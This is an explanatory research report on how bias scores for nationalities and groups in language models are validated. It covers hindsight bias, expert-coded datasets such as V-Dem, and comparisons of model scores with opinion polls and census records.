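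Attempts to replicate this result have been mixed, however. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replication studies, lists three attempts to replicate Fischhoff's paper. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants, finding that the averages with and without knowledge of the outcome were 0.6 standard deviations apart (*d* = 0.60). Two later attempts failed. In one, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), 431 Brazilians showed no significant difference, and the effect across all comparisons was only 0.12.

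A 1977 study by Slovic and Fischhoff is closer to the LABDet case because it concerned research results. They found that people who had seen an experiment's results thought them less surprising than people who considered the same results as a possibility. Chen and colleagues replicated this too, with 608 participants and an effect of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

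Having an explanation may strengthen the illusion. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1995 experiment by Wong in which people read about 12 studies of teaching, some with the real result and some with its opposite. The results seemed more obvious to people who also received an explanation. Munnich and colleagues found little sign of either bias in their own two experiments, with 112 online workers and 166 students. They suspect this was because every participant also had to explain the opposite result. If they are right, anyone interpreting bias scores could guard against the illusion by also writing an explanation for the opposite sign and checking whether it sounds any worse.

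The experiments suggest that when a ranking makes sense to a researcher, that is weak evidence that anyone could have predicted it. None of this proves that Köksal and colleagues fooled themselves.

### Results that would have been hard to explain the other way

Some of LABDet's results hold up better. A political scientist asked in advance would very likely have predicted that a Turkish model would rank Armenians near the bottom and that an Arabic model would do the same with Israelis. One could have explained a high Armenian score by noting that Armenians in Istanbul write in Turkish, but that would have sounded strained. A random ranking of 15 groups would put Armenians last only one time in 15, so the Turkish result is moderate evidence that the ranking is meaningful. However, the researchers picked this example from about 90 scores after seeing them all. The Arabic scores are also less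 trustworthy than the others.

The patterns also recur across languages. Syrians score low in Turkish, Dutch, German, French and English. If a coin toss decided whether each score was positive or negative, all five would be negative one time in 32. A quirk of one word, which may have affected the score for "Turk", can't easily explain a result that appears in five languages with separately written sentences. But the low scores could share a cause other than prejudice, because text in all five languages covers the war in Syria.

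The comparison with BERT's training text is the best support in the paper, since it requires no historical explanation. It also accounts for part of the unexplained score for Turks. The sentences about them were among the least positive, and a straight line through the other 29 groups predicts a LABDet score of about −0.18, which has the right sign but is much smaller in magnitude than the actual −0.48. The correlation doesn't depend on Turks, since excluding them lowers it only from 0.59 to about 0.54. However, the comparison doesn't show whether English text matches public opinion.

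### The same habit in an earlier study

*Mitigating Language-Dependent Ethnic Bias in BERT* (Ahn and Oh, 2021), published two years before LABDet, also used history to interpret bias scores. Ahn and Oh studied BERT models in English, German, Spanish, Korean, Turkish and Chinese. In one test, each model filled the gap in "A person from ___ is an enemy" with one of 30 countries. Ahn and Oh corrected for how common each country's name is and scaled the results to add up to 1, so an even share would be about 0.03.

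In Korean, Japan came first with 0.31, roughly nine times an even share. Japan ruled Korea from 1910 to 1945, and most historians would have guessed this result. The English and German results fit history less clearly. Ahn and Oh attribute Iraq's high position to its hostile relations with Western countries, but Iraq came second in English, with 0.08, and third in German, with 0.07. America came first in both languages, with 0.09, and Vietnam came second in German. Ahn and Oh don't explain the position of America or Vietnam.

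America ranks first in English, which is a reason to doubt the measure. English text often discusses America's enemies, so "America" and "enemy" occur together even when no one is calling Americans enemies. The same could be true of Iraq, in which case the historical explanation fits a score that doesn't measure hostility.

The Turkish and Chinese models ranked each other's countries first, which Ahn and Oh suggest may reflect conflict between China and Turkey. Köksal and colleagues found Armenians in last place in a Turkish model and could explain that historically too. The two studies used different lists of groups and different sentences, so both results might be right, but having a plausible historical explanation for each doesn't help us decide whether they are.

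Ahn and Oh rely less on history than Köksal and colleagues do. They word their explanations cautiously, and their main claim is that bias differs between languages. They measure the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two models assign identical probabilities and about 0.69 when their probabilities don't overlap at all. Across all their test sentences, it was 0.162 between English and German and 0.382 between English and Korean.

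### Expectations before results

In *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022) worked in the other direction. They began with research in psychology and political science, including findings that American conservatives report more prejudice than liberals toward groups that challenge traditional values. Based on this research, they expected embeddings trained on conservative news outlets to show more bias against women, African-American names and Islam than embeddings trained on liberal outlets, with neutral outlets in between.

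The researchers collected 520,798 articles from 47 American news sites and trained separate embeddings on the conservative, neutral and liberal ones. They applied the word-association test of Caliskan and colleagues, whose scores run from −2 to 2. The table gives the conservative score minus the liberal score, which should be positive everywhere.

| How they produced the embeddings | Gender | Ethnicity | Religion |
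|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, the standard method | +0.381 | +0.038 | −0.600 |
| A method that corrects for rare words | +0.131 | +0.103 | +0.015 |
| BERT with further training on the articles | +0.396 | −0.182 | −0.431 |
| BERT embeddings averaged over each word's uses in the articles | +0.036 | +0.010 | +0.040 |

With the standard method, gender came out as expected, ethnicity showed almost no difference and religion had the wrong sign. Nine of the 12 differences in the whole table are positive, as expected, but several are close to zero. Including the neutral outlets gives a harder test. The expected order, with liberal outlets lowest and conservative outlets highest, is one of six possible orders, so chance alone would produce it in about two of 12 cases, and it appeared in two.

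The failure doesn't necessarily mean the word-association test is invalid. The word2vec embeddings were so poor that their similarities barely correlated with human judgements of which words are alike (between −0.03 and 0.07), probably because there were too few articles. Spliethöver and colleagues also suggest that their word lists may have missed differences in vocabulary, such as conservative outlets writing "alien" where liberal ones write "immigrant". They thought it possible but unlikely that the articles didn't contain the expected biases.

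These reasons are post hoc too, so predicting first doesn't stop researchers from explaining away a bad result. But it leaves a record of what they expected, so a reader can count the misses. Publicly registering the predictions with a date, as Munnich and colleagues did for their experiments, would be stronger still, because it proves that the predictions came first. Köksal and colleagues could have written down an expected sign for each of the roughly 90 scores before running LABDet.

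## How reliable are political scientists' judgements about attitudes toward groups?

If Köksal and colleagues had asked political scientists to predict LABDet's scores in advance, the predictions would have been only as good as the experts' knowledge of public attitudes. There is little direct evidence on how good that knowledge is. The best evidence, from related tasks such as rating how much power minorities have, suggests that experts agree about extreme cases but often disagree about ordinary ones, and that averaging their answers doesn't remove the mistakes they share.

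### Turning judgements into data

Political scientists call a dataset expert-coded when its values are ratings given by specialists. One of the largest comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden that rates 182 countries every year. V-Dem uses experts because many features of democracy cannot be observed directly. Anyone can look up whether a parliament has the legal right to investigate the government, but judging how far it does so in practice takes detailed knowledge of the country.

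In *V-Dem Methodology v16*, Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026) report that more than 5,000 experts have contributed to V-Dem. Three-quarters have doctorates, and about two-thirds are nationals or residents of the country they rate. V-Dem turns away people with close ties to political parties, senior officials or politically affiliated think tanks. It aims for at least five experts on every question in every country, and they work separately. Experts also state their confidence in each rating on a scale from 1 to 100.

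Researchers at ETH Zurich and the University of California, Los Angeles introduced Ethnic Power Relations, a dataset that rates individual ethnic groups. *Integrating Data on Ethnicity, Geography and Conflict* (Vogt, Bormann and colleagues, 2015) describes the dataset, which includes a group if an organisation has claimed to represent it in national politics or if the state discriminates against it politically. *Measuring politically-relevant identity, with and without groups* (Marquardt, 2021) compares these data with the V-Dem question closest to group bias, which 1,100 experts had answered.

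| | V-Dem's question on social groups | Ethnic Power Relations (2014 version) |
|---|---|---|
| What receives a rating | A country in a given year | An ethnic group in a country in a given year |
| What the experts judge | Whether political power depends on caste, ethnicity, language, race, region or religion | How much power the group has in the national government |
| Possible answers | Five levels, from a minority group monopolising power (0) to roughly equal power (4) | Seven categories: monopoly, dominant, senior partner, junior partner, powerless, discriminated against, self-excluded |
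| Who decides | Usually about five experts, whose separate answers a statistical model combines | Regional experts and research assistants, then a committee and regional workshops |

Ethnic Power Relations settles differences between its experts through discussion, and sometimes consults more experts. It gives users one agreed category per group, so they can't tell how much the experts disagreed. V-Dem publishes each expert's ratings, which makes it more useful for studying reliability.

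### Power and treatment are not attitudes

Neither V-Dem nor Ethnic Power Relations could replace a panel that rates how the Turkish public regards Syrians. V-Dem gives Turkey a single number for all its social groups, so it can't be used to rank them. Ethnic Power Relations has separate entries for groups, such as the Kurds in Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria, but it doesn't cover how Turks regard Koreans or Americans. According to Marquardt, it also leaves out people who aren't citizens, which excludes most Syrian refugees.

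A group's power can also differ greatly from its popularity, as when a small elite that monopolises government is widely resented or a group without ministers is well liked. Ethnic Power Relations counts a group as included once a member holds a post such as president or cabinet minister, so African Americans moved from excluded to included when Barack Obama became president. White Americans' attitudes can't have changed that abruptly, and V-Dem's experts saw no large change in the distribution of power either.

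V-Dem also measures how states treat social groups. One of these measures covers property rights, access to justice, freedom of movement and freedom from forced labour, according to Our World in Data's *Equality of civil liberties across social groups index, 2022*. This is closer to discrimination, but a government can protect a minority that most citizens dislike, or persecute one they hardly think about.

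Expert-coded datasets that measure similar things can disagree because they define those things differently. Marquardt finds a strong overall correlation between V-Dem and Ethnic Power Relations, with striking exceptions. Ethnic Power Relations classifies North Korea as fully inclusive because ethnicity plays no part in who gets power there. V-Dem's experts rate it as highly exclusive, apparently because almost everyone is shut out of power. The datasets also disagree about Qatar, probably because V-Dem's experts had its large foreign population in mind.

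V-Dem's ratings of group equality are more closely related to its measures of civil liberties and electoral democracy than to the Ethnic Power Relations data. Marquardt concludes that the experts take a country's general level of inclusion into account, though some of the relationship may arise because V-Dem's experts also supplied many of the ratings behind the other two measures. Experts rating public attitudes could similarly be influenced by government policy. For example, an expert asked how Turks feel about Syrians might answer partly based on how the Turkish government treats Syrians.

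### How V-Dem's model allows for different raters

Two experts who see a country the same way may still choose different answers because one has stricter standards. Experts may also differ in how accurately they see a country. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) explains how V-Dem tries to correct for both.

The model assumes that each country has a true value *z* on a continuous scale, such as how equally its social groups share power. Expert *r* perceives this value with some error:

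perceived value = *z* + *e*, where *e* averages 0 and has standard deviation *σᵣ*

A reliable expert has a small *σᵣ*. The expert then converts the perceived value into one of the five answers, using personal cut-off points *τ*. If *τₖ* is the expert's upper cut-off for answer *k* and *τₖ₋₁* the lower one, the probability of that answer is

*P*(answer = *k*) = Φ((*τₖ* − *z*)/*σᵣ*) − Φ((*τₖ₋₁* − *z*)/*σᵣ*)

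where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

Suppose a country's true value is 0.5 and two experts both have a *σ* of 0.5. The lenient expert answers "3 or higher" when they perceive a value above 0.2, and the strict expert only when they perceive one above 0.8. The lenient expert then answers "3 or higher" 73% of the time and the strict expert 27% of the time, although they perceive the country equally well. If the lenient expert's *σ* were 2, the 73% would drop to 56%, not much better than chance.

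The ratings alone often can't show whether an expert is strict or a country is doing badly. If Danish experts all give Denmark a 4 and Turkish experts all give Turkey a 2, either explanation would fit. V-Dem therefore asks some experts to rate a second country, and more than 600 have done so. It also uses anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary countries that any expert can rate. Someone who gives a vignette a 2 when most others give it a 3 is probably strict. When there is little of this evidence, the model assumes that an expert's cut-offs between ratings resemble those of others rating the same country. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that they still don't have enough overlapping ratings to rule out problems in comparing countries.

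The model then combines the experts' perceptions, giving more weight to reliable experts. In simplified form:

estimate = (starting value + Σ *wᵣ* × perceived valueᵣ) / (1 + Σ *wᵣ*)

The starting value is based on the experts' average answer, weighted by their stated confidence, and *wᵣ* is larger for more reliable experts. If the starting value is 0 and three experts perceive 0.6, 0.5 and −1.0, with weights of 2, 2 and 0.3, the estimate is (1.2 + 1.0 − 0.3)/5.3 ≈ 0.36, whereas a plain average would be 0.03. Nobody observes the perceptions, so a computer estimates them together with the cut-offs and the reliabilities. It produces 1,800 plausible values for each score, and V-Dem publishes the median with a margin of uncertainty.

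The model estimates experts' reliability largely from how much they agree with each other. If four experts repeat a common misconception and the fifth knows better, the fifth may look unreliable and be given less weight. Pemstein and colleagues say that the model "largely assumes away" systematic biases other than differences in strictness.

Strictness is the lesser problem when validating a bias measure. If the same experts rate every group on a list, a strict expert gives all the groups lower ratings and the ranking hardly changes. Errors about particular groups, such as overestimating hostility toward Muslims and underestimating it toward Armenians, would distort the ranking, and V-Dem's model isn't designed to correct them.

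### How much the experts disagree

Pemstein and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with ratings of political killings by the state, from 0 (systematic) to 4 (none). The experts were unanimous about Germany during the Holocaust and Cambodia during its genocide. They disagreed much more about Cambodia in other years. Even after the model's corrections, the plausible answers for Cambodia often covered three of the five categories, compared with two for Germany and the United States. Cambodia also had fewer raters.

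Political scientists may well likewise agree more about which groups a public likes most and least than about the groups in between. Specialists on Turkey would probably agree that the public is cool toward Armenians, but they might disagree about whether it prefers Moroccans or Ukrainians. Expert ratings would then be a good check on the ends of a model's ranking but a poor one on the middle, where most groups are.

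V-Dem has also looked for personal characteristics that affect ratings, using a questionnaire about its experts' age, sex, education, employment and views on democracy. Coppedge and colleagues found that the only consistent predictor was whether experts came from the country they were rating. Those who did were harsher than foreigners. If this applies to public attitudes too, a panel of Turkish political scientists would describe Turkish society as more prejudiced than a panel of foreign specialists would, and it isn't obvious which panel would be right.

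Coppedge and colleagues also check V-Dem's index of electoral democracy against two older measures. It correlates at 0.85 with a measure from the Polity project and at 0.90 with Freedom House's ratings of political rights. This is some evidence against large random mistakes, but weaker evidence against mistakes the measures share, since Polity and Freedom House also rely on human judgement.

### Errors that experts share

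Adding experts reduces only the errors that differ between them. If each rating is the truth plus an error common to all experts plus a personal error, then the average of *n* experts has

error variance = *σ*²(shared) + *σ*²(personal)/*n*

If the shared error has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the personal error 1, the error variance of the panel's average is 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45 with five experts and 0.25 + 0.02 = 0.27 with fifty. It stays above 0.25 however many experts are added, because averaging reduces only the personal error.

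Political scientists have argued about whether democracy ratings contain an error of this kind. Most indices that use expert judgement show democracy declining around the world in recent years. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng looked instead at facts that require little judgement, such as how incumbents perform in elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the past decade. They suggest that experts may have become more pessimistic, perhaps because democratic decline receives so much attention. They also accept that leaders may be undermining democracy in subtle ways that only an informed observer would notice.

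Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, who work with V-Dem, replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They argue that the objective indicators capture only part of democracy, and they doubt that growing pessimism explains the decline in the ratings. Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues take a middle position in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024). They trained a statistical model to predict the expert-based indices from easily observable facts alone. The predicted scores also declined, but later and less steeply than some of the original indices. This is consistent with some bias among the experts, but it could also mean that the observable facts missed part of the decline in democracy.

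Experts on prejudice could share a mistaken impression because they all read the news. If coverage of Syrians in Germany grew more hostile while ordinary Germans' opinions stayed the same, experts might overestimate the public's hostility. A language model trained on that coverage would reflect its hostility too, so the experts and the model could agree and both be wrong about the public.

Their political views could be another shared influence. Langbert's *Homogenous* (2018) found about eight registered Democrats for every registered Republican among political science professors at leading American liberal arts colleges. This doesn't show that their ratings are biased, and most of V-Dem's experts aren't American. But if people on the left tend to see more prejudice than there is, or people on the right less, averaging the ratings of a panel drawn mostly from one side would not remove the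 error. V-Dem's questionnaire is only partly reassuring here, because it covers democracy rather than prejudice.

### When a label changes the judgement

Experiments with political texts show how a rater's expectations can affect a judgement. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2018) took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian party manifestos and asked ten coders whether each was positive, negative or neutral. They removed the original party names and randomly assigned either a label for the Greens, the Social Democrats, the centre-right People's Party or the far-right Freedom Party, or no label. One statement, which almost any party could have written, supports "a modern and objective immigration policy".

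The Green label made coders 22 percentage points more likely to call a statement positive. The Freedom Party label made negative judgements more likely, and the two centrist labels had no detectable effect. Using the label can be a sensible way to interpret a vague sentence, since "objective" may well mean something different in a Freedom Party manifesto. But it means the coders' ratings partly reflected what they already believed about the parties.

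Language models have this problem too. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) gave the same statements to two OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) and two Llama models from Meta. In the analysis closest to the original study, the Green label raised the probability of a positive judgement by about 46 percentage points, twice the effect on people. The effect was 14 points in a more conservative analysis, so its exact size is uncertain. The centrist labels also affected the models' judgements, but not the human coders'.

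Agreement between the models and the human coders was poor too. Vallejo Vera and Driggers measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The averages for the four models ranged from 0.43 to 0.56, below the 0.67 that researchers often treat as a minimum. GPT-4o's alpha was 0.68 on statements labelled Social Democrat and 0.37 on those labelled Freedom Party. All four models are now old, but the result is a reason not to replace a panel of experts with a language model. A language model would be an especially bad judge for validating a bias measure, because it might have learned the same associations as the model under test.

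Raters' leanings can also bias a measuring instrument. Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024) examined this in *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models*. They had trained a Polish model to rate the emotional tone of political texts, using 10,000 examples labelled by 20 annotators. They then gave it the names of well-known politicians, which shouldn't have any emotional tone on their own. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model rated politicians from the main opposition coalition almost 6 points higher than those from the ruling right-wing coalition, after allowing for gender.

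To find the cause, the researchers deleted the 459 texts that mentioned these politicians and retrained the model. The gap fell to about 1.6 points. They conclude that much of the bias came from annotators who gave overly negative ratings to texts about politicians they disliked, even though they had been told to rate the text and not their own reaction.

That is plausible, but deleting the texts also removed any hostile language they contained, which could also explain the result. The researchers argue against this second explanation by showing that the average rating of the texts about a politician did not account for the model's score. However, the same annotators gave those ratings, so the ratings reflect both the tone of the texts and any bias the annotators had. The annotators' political views also don't fully match the model's preferences. All 15 annotators who answered a later questionnaire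 supported gay people's freedom to live as they wish, yet the model also favoured politicians from the far-right opposition over those from the government.

The Polish study is limited evidence about political scientists because its annotators, whom the researchers call experts, were psychology students. It is mainly evidence about sentiment programs trained on people's ratings of political text. LABDet's classifier avoids this particular problem because it learned from sentences without nationalities.

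The experiments also show which information researchers can hide from a panel. They can hide party labels when they want experts to judge the text alone, but experts rating attitudes toward Syrians have to see the word "Syrian", so any preconceptions about Syrians will affect their ratings. Researchers can still hide the language model's scores, which would prevent experts from adjusting their ratings to match.

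### Knowing the past and predicting the future

Social scientists have a poor record of forecasting social change, and some of the evidence concerns prejudice. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports on two tournaments in which teams of social scientists received about three years of past data and predicted monthly values for up to a year ahead. The topics included bias against African Americans and Asian Americans, stereotypes about gender and careers, political polarisation and life satisfaction in the United States.

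In the first tournament, 86 teams made 359 forecasts. In the second, six months later, 120 teams made 546, and earlier participants could revise theirs using the new data. The organisers divided each forecast's average error by the typical month-to-month change in the past data to compare topics measured on different scales.

On average, the social scientists' forecasts were no more accurate than those of very simple statistical models. One model predicted the historical average for every month, another assumed the latest value would change only at random, and a third extended a straight line through the past data. The scientists also did no better than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Teams tended to do better if they had expertise in the topic or used simple models based on past data.

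The tournaments covered May 2020 to April 2021, an unusual period that included the pandemic and the protests after the murder of George Floyd, and many of the participants weren't political scientists. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that social scientists have a good sense of how fast prejudice changes.

Validating a bias measure, however, requires experts to judge past attitudes, because a model trained on text up to 2019 can only reflect attitudes from 2019 or earlier. This should be easier than forecasting, because they can draw on surveys, election campaigns and research that already exist. An expert could know how Germans regarded Turks in 2019 without being able to predict how they will regard them in 2030.

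The difference is smaller when nobody has studied the attitude in question. An expert who has never seen a survey of Turkish opinion about Koreans must work it out from history and general theories of prejudice, much as a forecaster would, so the tournaments are relevant to this kind of guess. Experts' judgements about the past may also be affected by hindsight bias if they have already seen the model's scores.

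### Where the expertise runs out

Experts are hardest to find where outside evidence would be most useful. V-Dem struggles to find five qualified people for some small and little-studied countries, and sometimes asks one person to answer the questions on every topic. For the years before 1900, it generally has only one or two experts per country. Elsewhere it recruits a majority of local experts, but it can't do so for North Korea. Its model's estimates are more uncertain in such cases, but the model can't make up for the missing knowledge.

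Even in a well-studied country, no expert knows every subject. Coppedge and colleagues note that very few experts can cover more than two to four of V-Dem's 15 topics. Experts judging attitudes toward 15 nationalities would face a similar limit. A specialist on refugees might judge Turkish attitudes toward Syrians very well but know no more than other educated Turks about attitudes toward Koreans.

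Asking experts how confident they are, as V-Dem does, would partly solve this problem. In V-Dem's data, more confident experts also tend to be more reliable. Panel members could report their confidence for each group separately and skip groups they know nothing about. Otherwise, a reader who saw only the average rating for Koreans couldn't tell whether it came from two people who had studied the question or a dozen who were guessing.

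## Do bias scores agree with opinion polls and historical records?

Bias scores agree moderately with opinion polls and historical records, but the agreement varies greatly between models and between kinds of group. In the most direct test, GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.62 with polls about nationalities and at 0.15 with polls about religions. Because a poll result is a recorded number, it is easier to see when a score disagrees with a poll than with a historical interpretation. However, the poll may measure something different from the score, and many groups have no poll data.

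### Recent models beside survey data

The newest comparisons mostly concern attitudes related to group bias rather than scores for nationalities. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) compares how people and language models rate Standard Dutch and Straattaal, a street language that developed among young people of many ethnic backgrounds. Within each variety, the models' average ratings had correlations with people's ranging from 0.37 (Google's Gemma 3) to 0.94 (OpenAI's GPT-5.1). But bias is the difference between the ratings of the two varieties, and the correlations for those differences ranged from −0.54 to 0.71. Ratings within each variety can correlate even if the models' bias is the opposite of people's, for example because people and models both rate every way of speaking as more "normal" than "posh".

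Studies of gender bias have better human data, but those data don't always match what the models are asked. In *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, a 100-item personality questionnaire about a job candidate they had supposedly decided to hire, changing only the candidate's sex. In Korean, Claude rated women as more emotional than men by 2.04 standard deviations, about five times the gap of 0.41 between Korean women and men who described themselves. Across all models and languages, the gaps covered a range 2.5 times as wide as the range of human gaps across 48 countries.

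However, the human figures are self-descriptions, which the researchers warn differ from ratings of a stranger. Claude clearly exaggerates the difference that Koreans report between themselves, but nobody asked Korean employers about the same candidate, so we don't know whether it stereotypes more than they would. The overall scores can also hide disagreement on individual traits. Syn-Pro, a model built for Japan, came close to the Japanese figure (0.54 against 0.47), but only because it overstated the difference in sentimentality and understated the differences in fearfulness and anxiety.

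Another approach is to have a model answer a survey in the role of a respondent. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, did this with two small models and 42 questions from the European Social Survey, some of them about immigration. When the models were told only the respondent's age and gender, the median correlation between simulated and real averages for 30 countries was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and adding further personal details did not consistently raise it further.

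Wang also predicted each country's answers from its neighbours' real answers, without a language model. This ranked the countries about as well as the language models, which had a correlation of 0.52, and came closer to the actual levels. On questions with a reversed scale, the models could rank countries backwards when the prompt gave only a range of numbers. Naming the ends of the scale in words fixed this. A negative correlation with a poll could therefore come from a badly presented scale.

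The study closest to LABDet's subject is the slightly older *Exploring Changes in Nation Perception with Nationality-Assigned Personas in LLMs* (2024). Kamruzzaman and Kim told models to answer as a person of a given nationality, then asked which country came to mind for adjectives such as "brutal". A country's score was the share of positive adjectives among those for which the model named it. They compared the scores for the United States with surveys of how ten countries see it. The correlation was 0.68 for Llama 3.1, 0.57 for Mistral, 0.41 for Gemma 2 and −0.05 for GPT-4o. With ten countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so only Llama 3.1's correlation is significant. The scores also differed from the survey values by 34 to 38 points on average. GPT-4o often declined to name a country for negative adjectives, which may have removed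 many of the answers that would have shown dislike.

### Asking how one group feels about another

Tanaka, Sasano and Takeda (2024), in *Are Social Sentiments Inherent in LLMs?*, asked five chat models how nationalities, religions and races view one another. The questions, such as "Do Chinese people like Russian people?" and "How do Catholics view Muslims?", came from six yes-no templates and six open ones. The models answered each question three times. VADER, a sentiment program that uses a dictionary of positive and negative words, scored every answer from −1 to +1. The researchers averaged the scores for each pair of groups and correlated the averages with polls.

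The lower part of the table gives the correlations for a mixture of yes-no and open questions.

| | Nationalities | Religions | Races and ethnicities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollster | Japan Press Research Institute, 2022 | Pew Research Center, 2022 | Pew Research Center, 2019 |
| Respondents | About 1,000 per nationality | 10,588 Americans | 6,637 Americans |
| Poll value | Percentage with a favourable view | Percentage favourable minus percentage unfavourable | Average rating from 0 to 100 |
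| Pairs of groups | 42 | 36 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

Each pair consists of a group and a group it rated, leaving out self-ratings. Six nationalities (Chinese, French, British, Korean, Thai and American) rated one another, the Japanese and the Russians, which gives 6 × 8 − 6 = 42 pairs. Six religious groups, counting atheists, rated one another and Muslims, which gives 6 × 7 − 6 = 36. Four racial groups rated one another, which gives 4 × 4 − 4 = 12.

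All the correlations are positive. All five for nationalities are statistically significant, though Llama 2 13B's only barely, compared with three for religions and none for races. GPT-4's correlation of 0.52 for races is much weaker evidence than its similar figure for nationalities. Fisher's transformation, applied earlier to LABDet's 0.59, gives 95% intervals for GPT-4 of about 0.39 to 0.78 for nationalities, −0.19 to 0.46 for religions and −0.07 to 0.84 for races.

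GPT-4's poor result for religions is surprising, since the older GPT-3.5 did much better. Tanaka and colleagues expected open questions to draw out more than yes-no questions, because newer models avoid direct answers on sensitive subjects. But for GPT-4 and religions, open questions did slightly worse than yes-no questions (0.11 against 0.21).

Even the intervals are too narrow, because they treat the pairs as independent when several share a group. If most publics dislike Russians, up to six of the 42 poll values are low for the same reason, and a model that has learned this one fact gets all six roughly right. In the extreme case, where opinions depend only on who is being rated, the 42 pairs contain no more information than eight cases, one for each nationality. A correlation of 0.62 across eight cases would not be significant, because the threshold is about 0.71. The real situation is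 somewhere between this extreme and full independence.

A fairer test would shuffle whole groups instead of single pairs. The researcher would randomly reassign the group names in the poll, so that every value for Catholics moved to, say, atheists, and count how often a shuffled poll matched the model's scores as well as the real one did. No analysis of the four racial groups can provide much stronger evidence than this test, which has only 24 ways to assign their names. Even a perfect match would have a 1 in 24 probability of arising by chance, which barely meets the 5% threshold.

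In the nationality poll, the pollster asked about other countries, whereas Tanaka and colleagues asked the models about people. Someone who disapproves of the Russian government may have nothing against Russians. The researchers also asked the models to report other people's feelings, so a high correlation could reflect knowledge of public opinion rather than bias in the model.

### Two models trained on partisan tweets

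The earlier *COMMUNITYLM* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2022) trained one copy of GPT-2 on 4.8 million tweets by Americans who followed only Republican politicians, and another on as many tweets by people who followed only Democratic ones. Each copy completed phrases such as "Asian people are the" 1,000 times instead of answering questions about opinion, and a sentiment program rated the completions.

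The researchers compared the results with a 2020 survey of 3,080 adults by the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic project that surveys voters. It included "feeling thermometers", on which people rated 16 public figures and 14 groups from 0 (unfavourable) to 100 (favourable). The tweets stopped on the day the survey began, so the models can't have learned the answers from text about the results.

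The task was to say which party's supporters felt warmer toward each of 30 items. The best version was right 97.3% of the time, or on about 29 items. This is less impressive because much simpler methods also did well. Always answering "Democrats" would score 70%, since Democrats were warmer toward 21 of the 30. Finding the tweets that mention a name and rating those got 28 right, without any language model. Most of the items were also easy. For example, Republicans gave Donald Trump 78 points and Democrats gave him 18.

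The racial and ethnic groups were harder, because the parties' ratings are closer together.

| Group | Democrats' average rating | Republicans' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Asian people | 69.0 | 63.4 |
| White people | 71.3 | 77.2 |
| Hispanic people | 71.3 | 63.6 |
| Black people | 76.2 | 66.5 |
| Illegal immigrants | 56.2 | 26.3 |

When the best version made a mistake, it was usually about White people, one of only four racial or ethnic groups on the list. The main result is therefore mostly evidence that the method can tell the parties apart on partisan subjects. It provides little evidence about prejudice toward minorities.

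Choosing the warmer party is also easier than ranking groups within a party, as LABDet does within a country. Jiang and colleagues tried ranking, but only for the public figures. Andrew Yang, a Democratic presidential candidate, scored very highly in both models, but in the survey he came eleventh of 16 among Democrats and eighth among Republicans. The researchers suspect that Twitter users liked Yang more than the public did.

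Predicting the actual ratings is harder still. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) uses GPT-3.5's simulated answers to the same thermometers to estimate the 2020 averages, and sets the margins using the errors from an earlier wave. The margins included the real average in 97% of cases, but half of them were at least 29.8 points wide, three times the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' ratings of Black people.

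### A century of American text

Opinion polls can't validate a measure of attitudes in 1910, because there weren't any. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, used the United States census instead. They took embeddings trained separately on books and other text from each decade between 1910 and 1990, as well as a newer set trained on Google News. For an occupation with embedding *w*, the gender score is

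bias(*w*) = ‖*w* − *m*‖ − ‖*w* − *f*‖

where *m* and *f* are the average embeddings of male and female words, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two embeddings. The score is positive if the occupation is closer to the female words.

In the Google News embeddings, the scores correlated with women's share of each occupation at about 0.68 (*r*² = 0.46). Occupations with equal numbers of men and women scored about zero, so the measure has a natural zero point, which LABDet lacks. The correlation was significant in every decade, and a given score corresponded to about the same share of women throughout. The average score moved toward women after the 1950s, as more women took these jobs.

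The census records who does a job, however, and a stereotype is a belief about who does it. Garg and colleagues had ratings from online workers of how strongly people associate each occupation with men or women. These explained 66% of the variation in the scores, compared with 41% for the census figures on the same occupations. When the researchers put both into one statistical model, only the stereotype ratings still made a significant difference. The embeddings had apparently picked up what people believe about jobs as well as who does them. (The online workers may not represent the American public.)

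In surveys from 1977 and 1990, people rated how typical 230 adjectives were of men or women. The embedding scores from the matching decades correlated significantly with both sets of ratings. This is the strongest historical check in the study because it compares the scores with attitudes recorded at the time.

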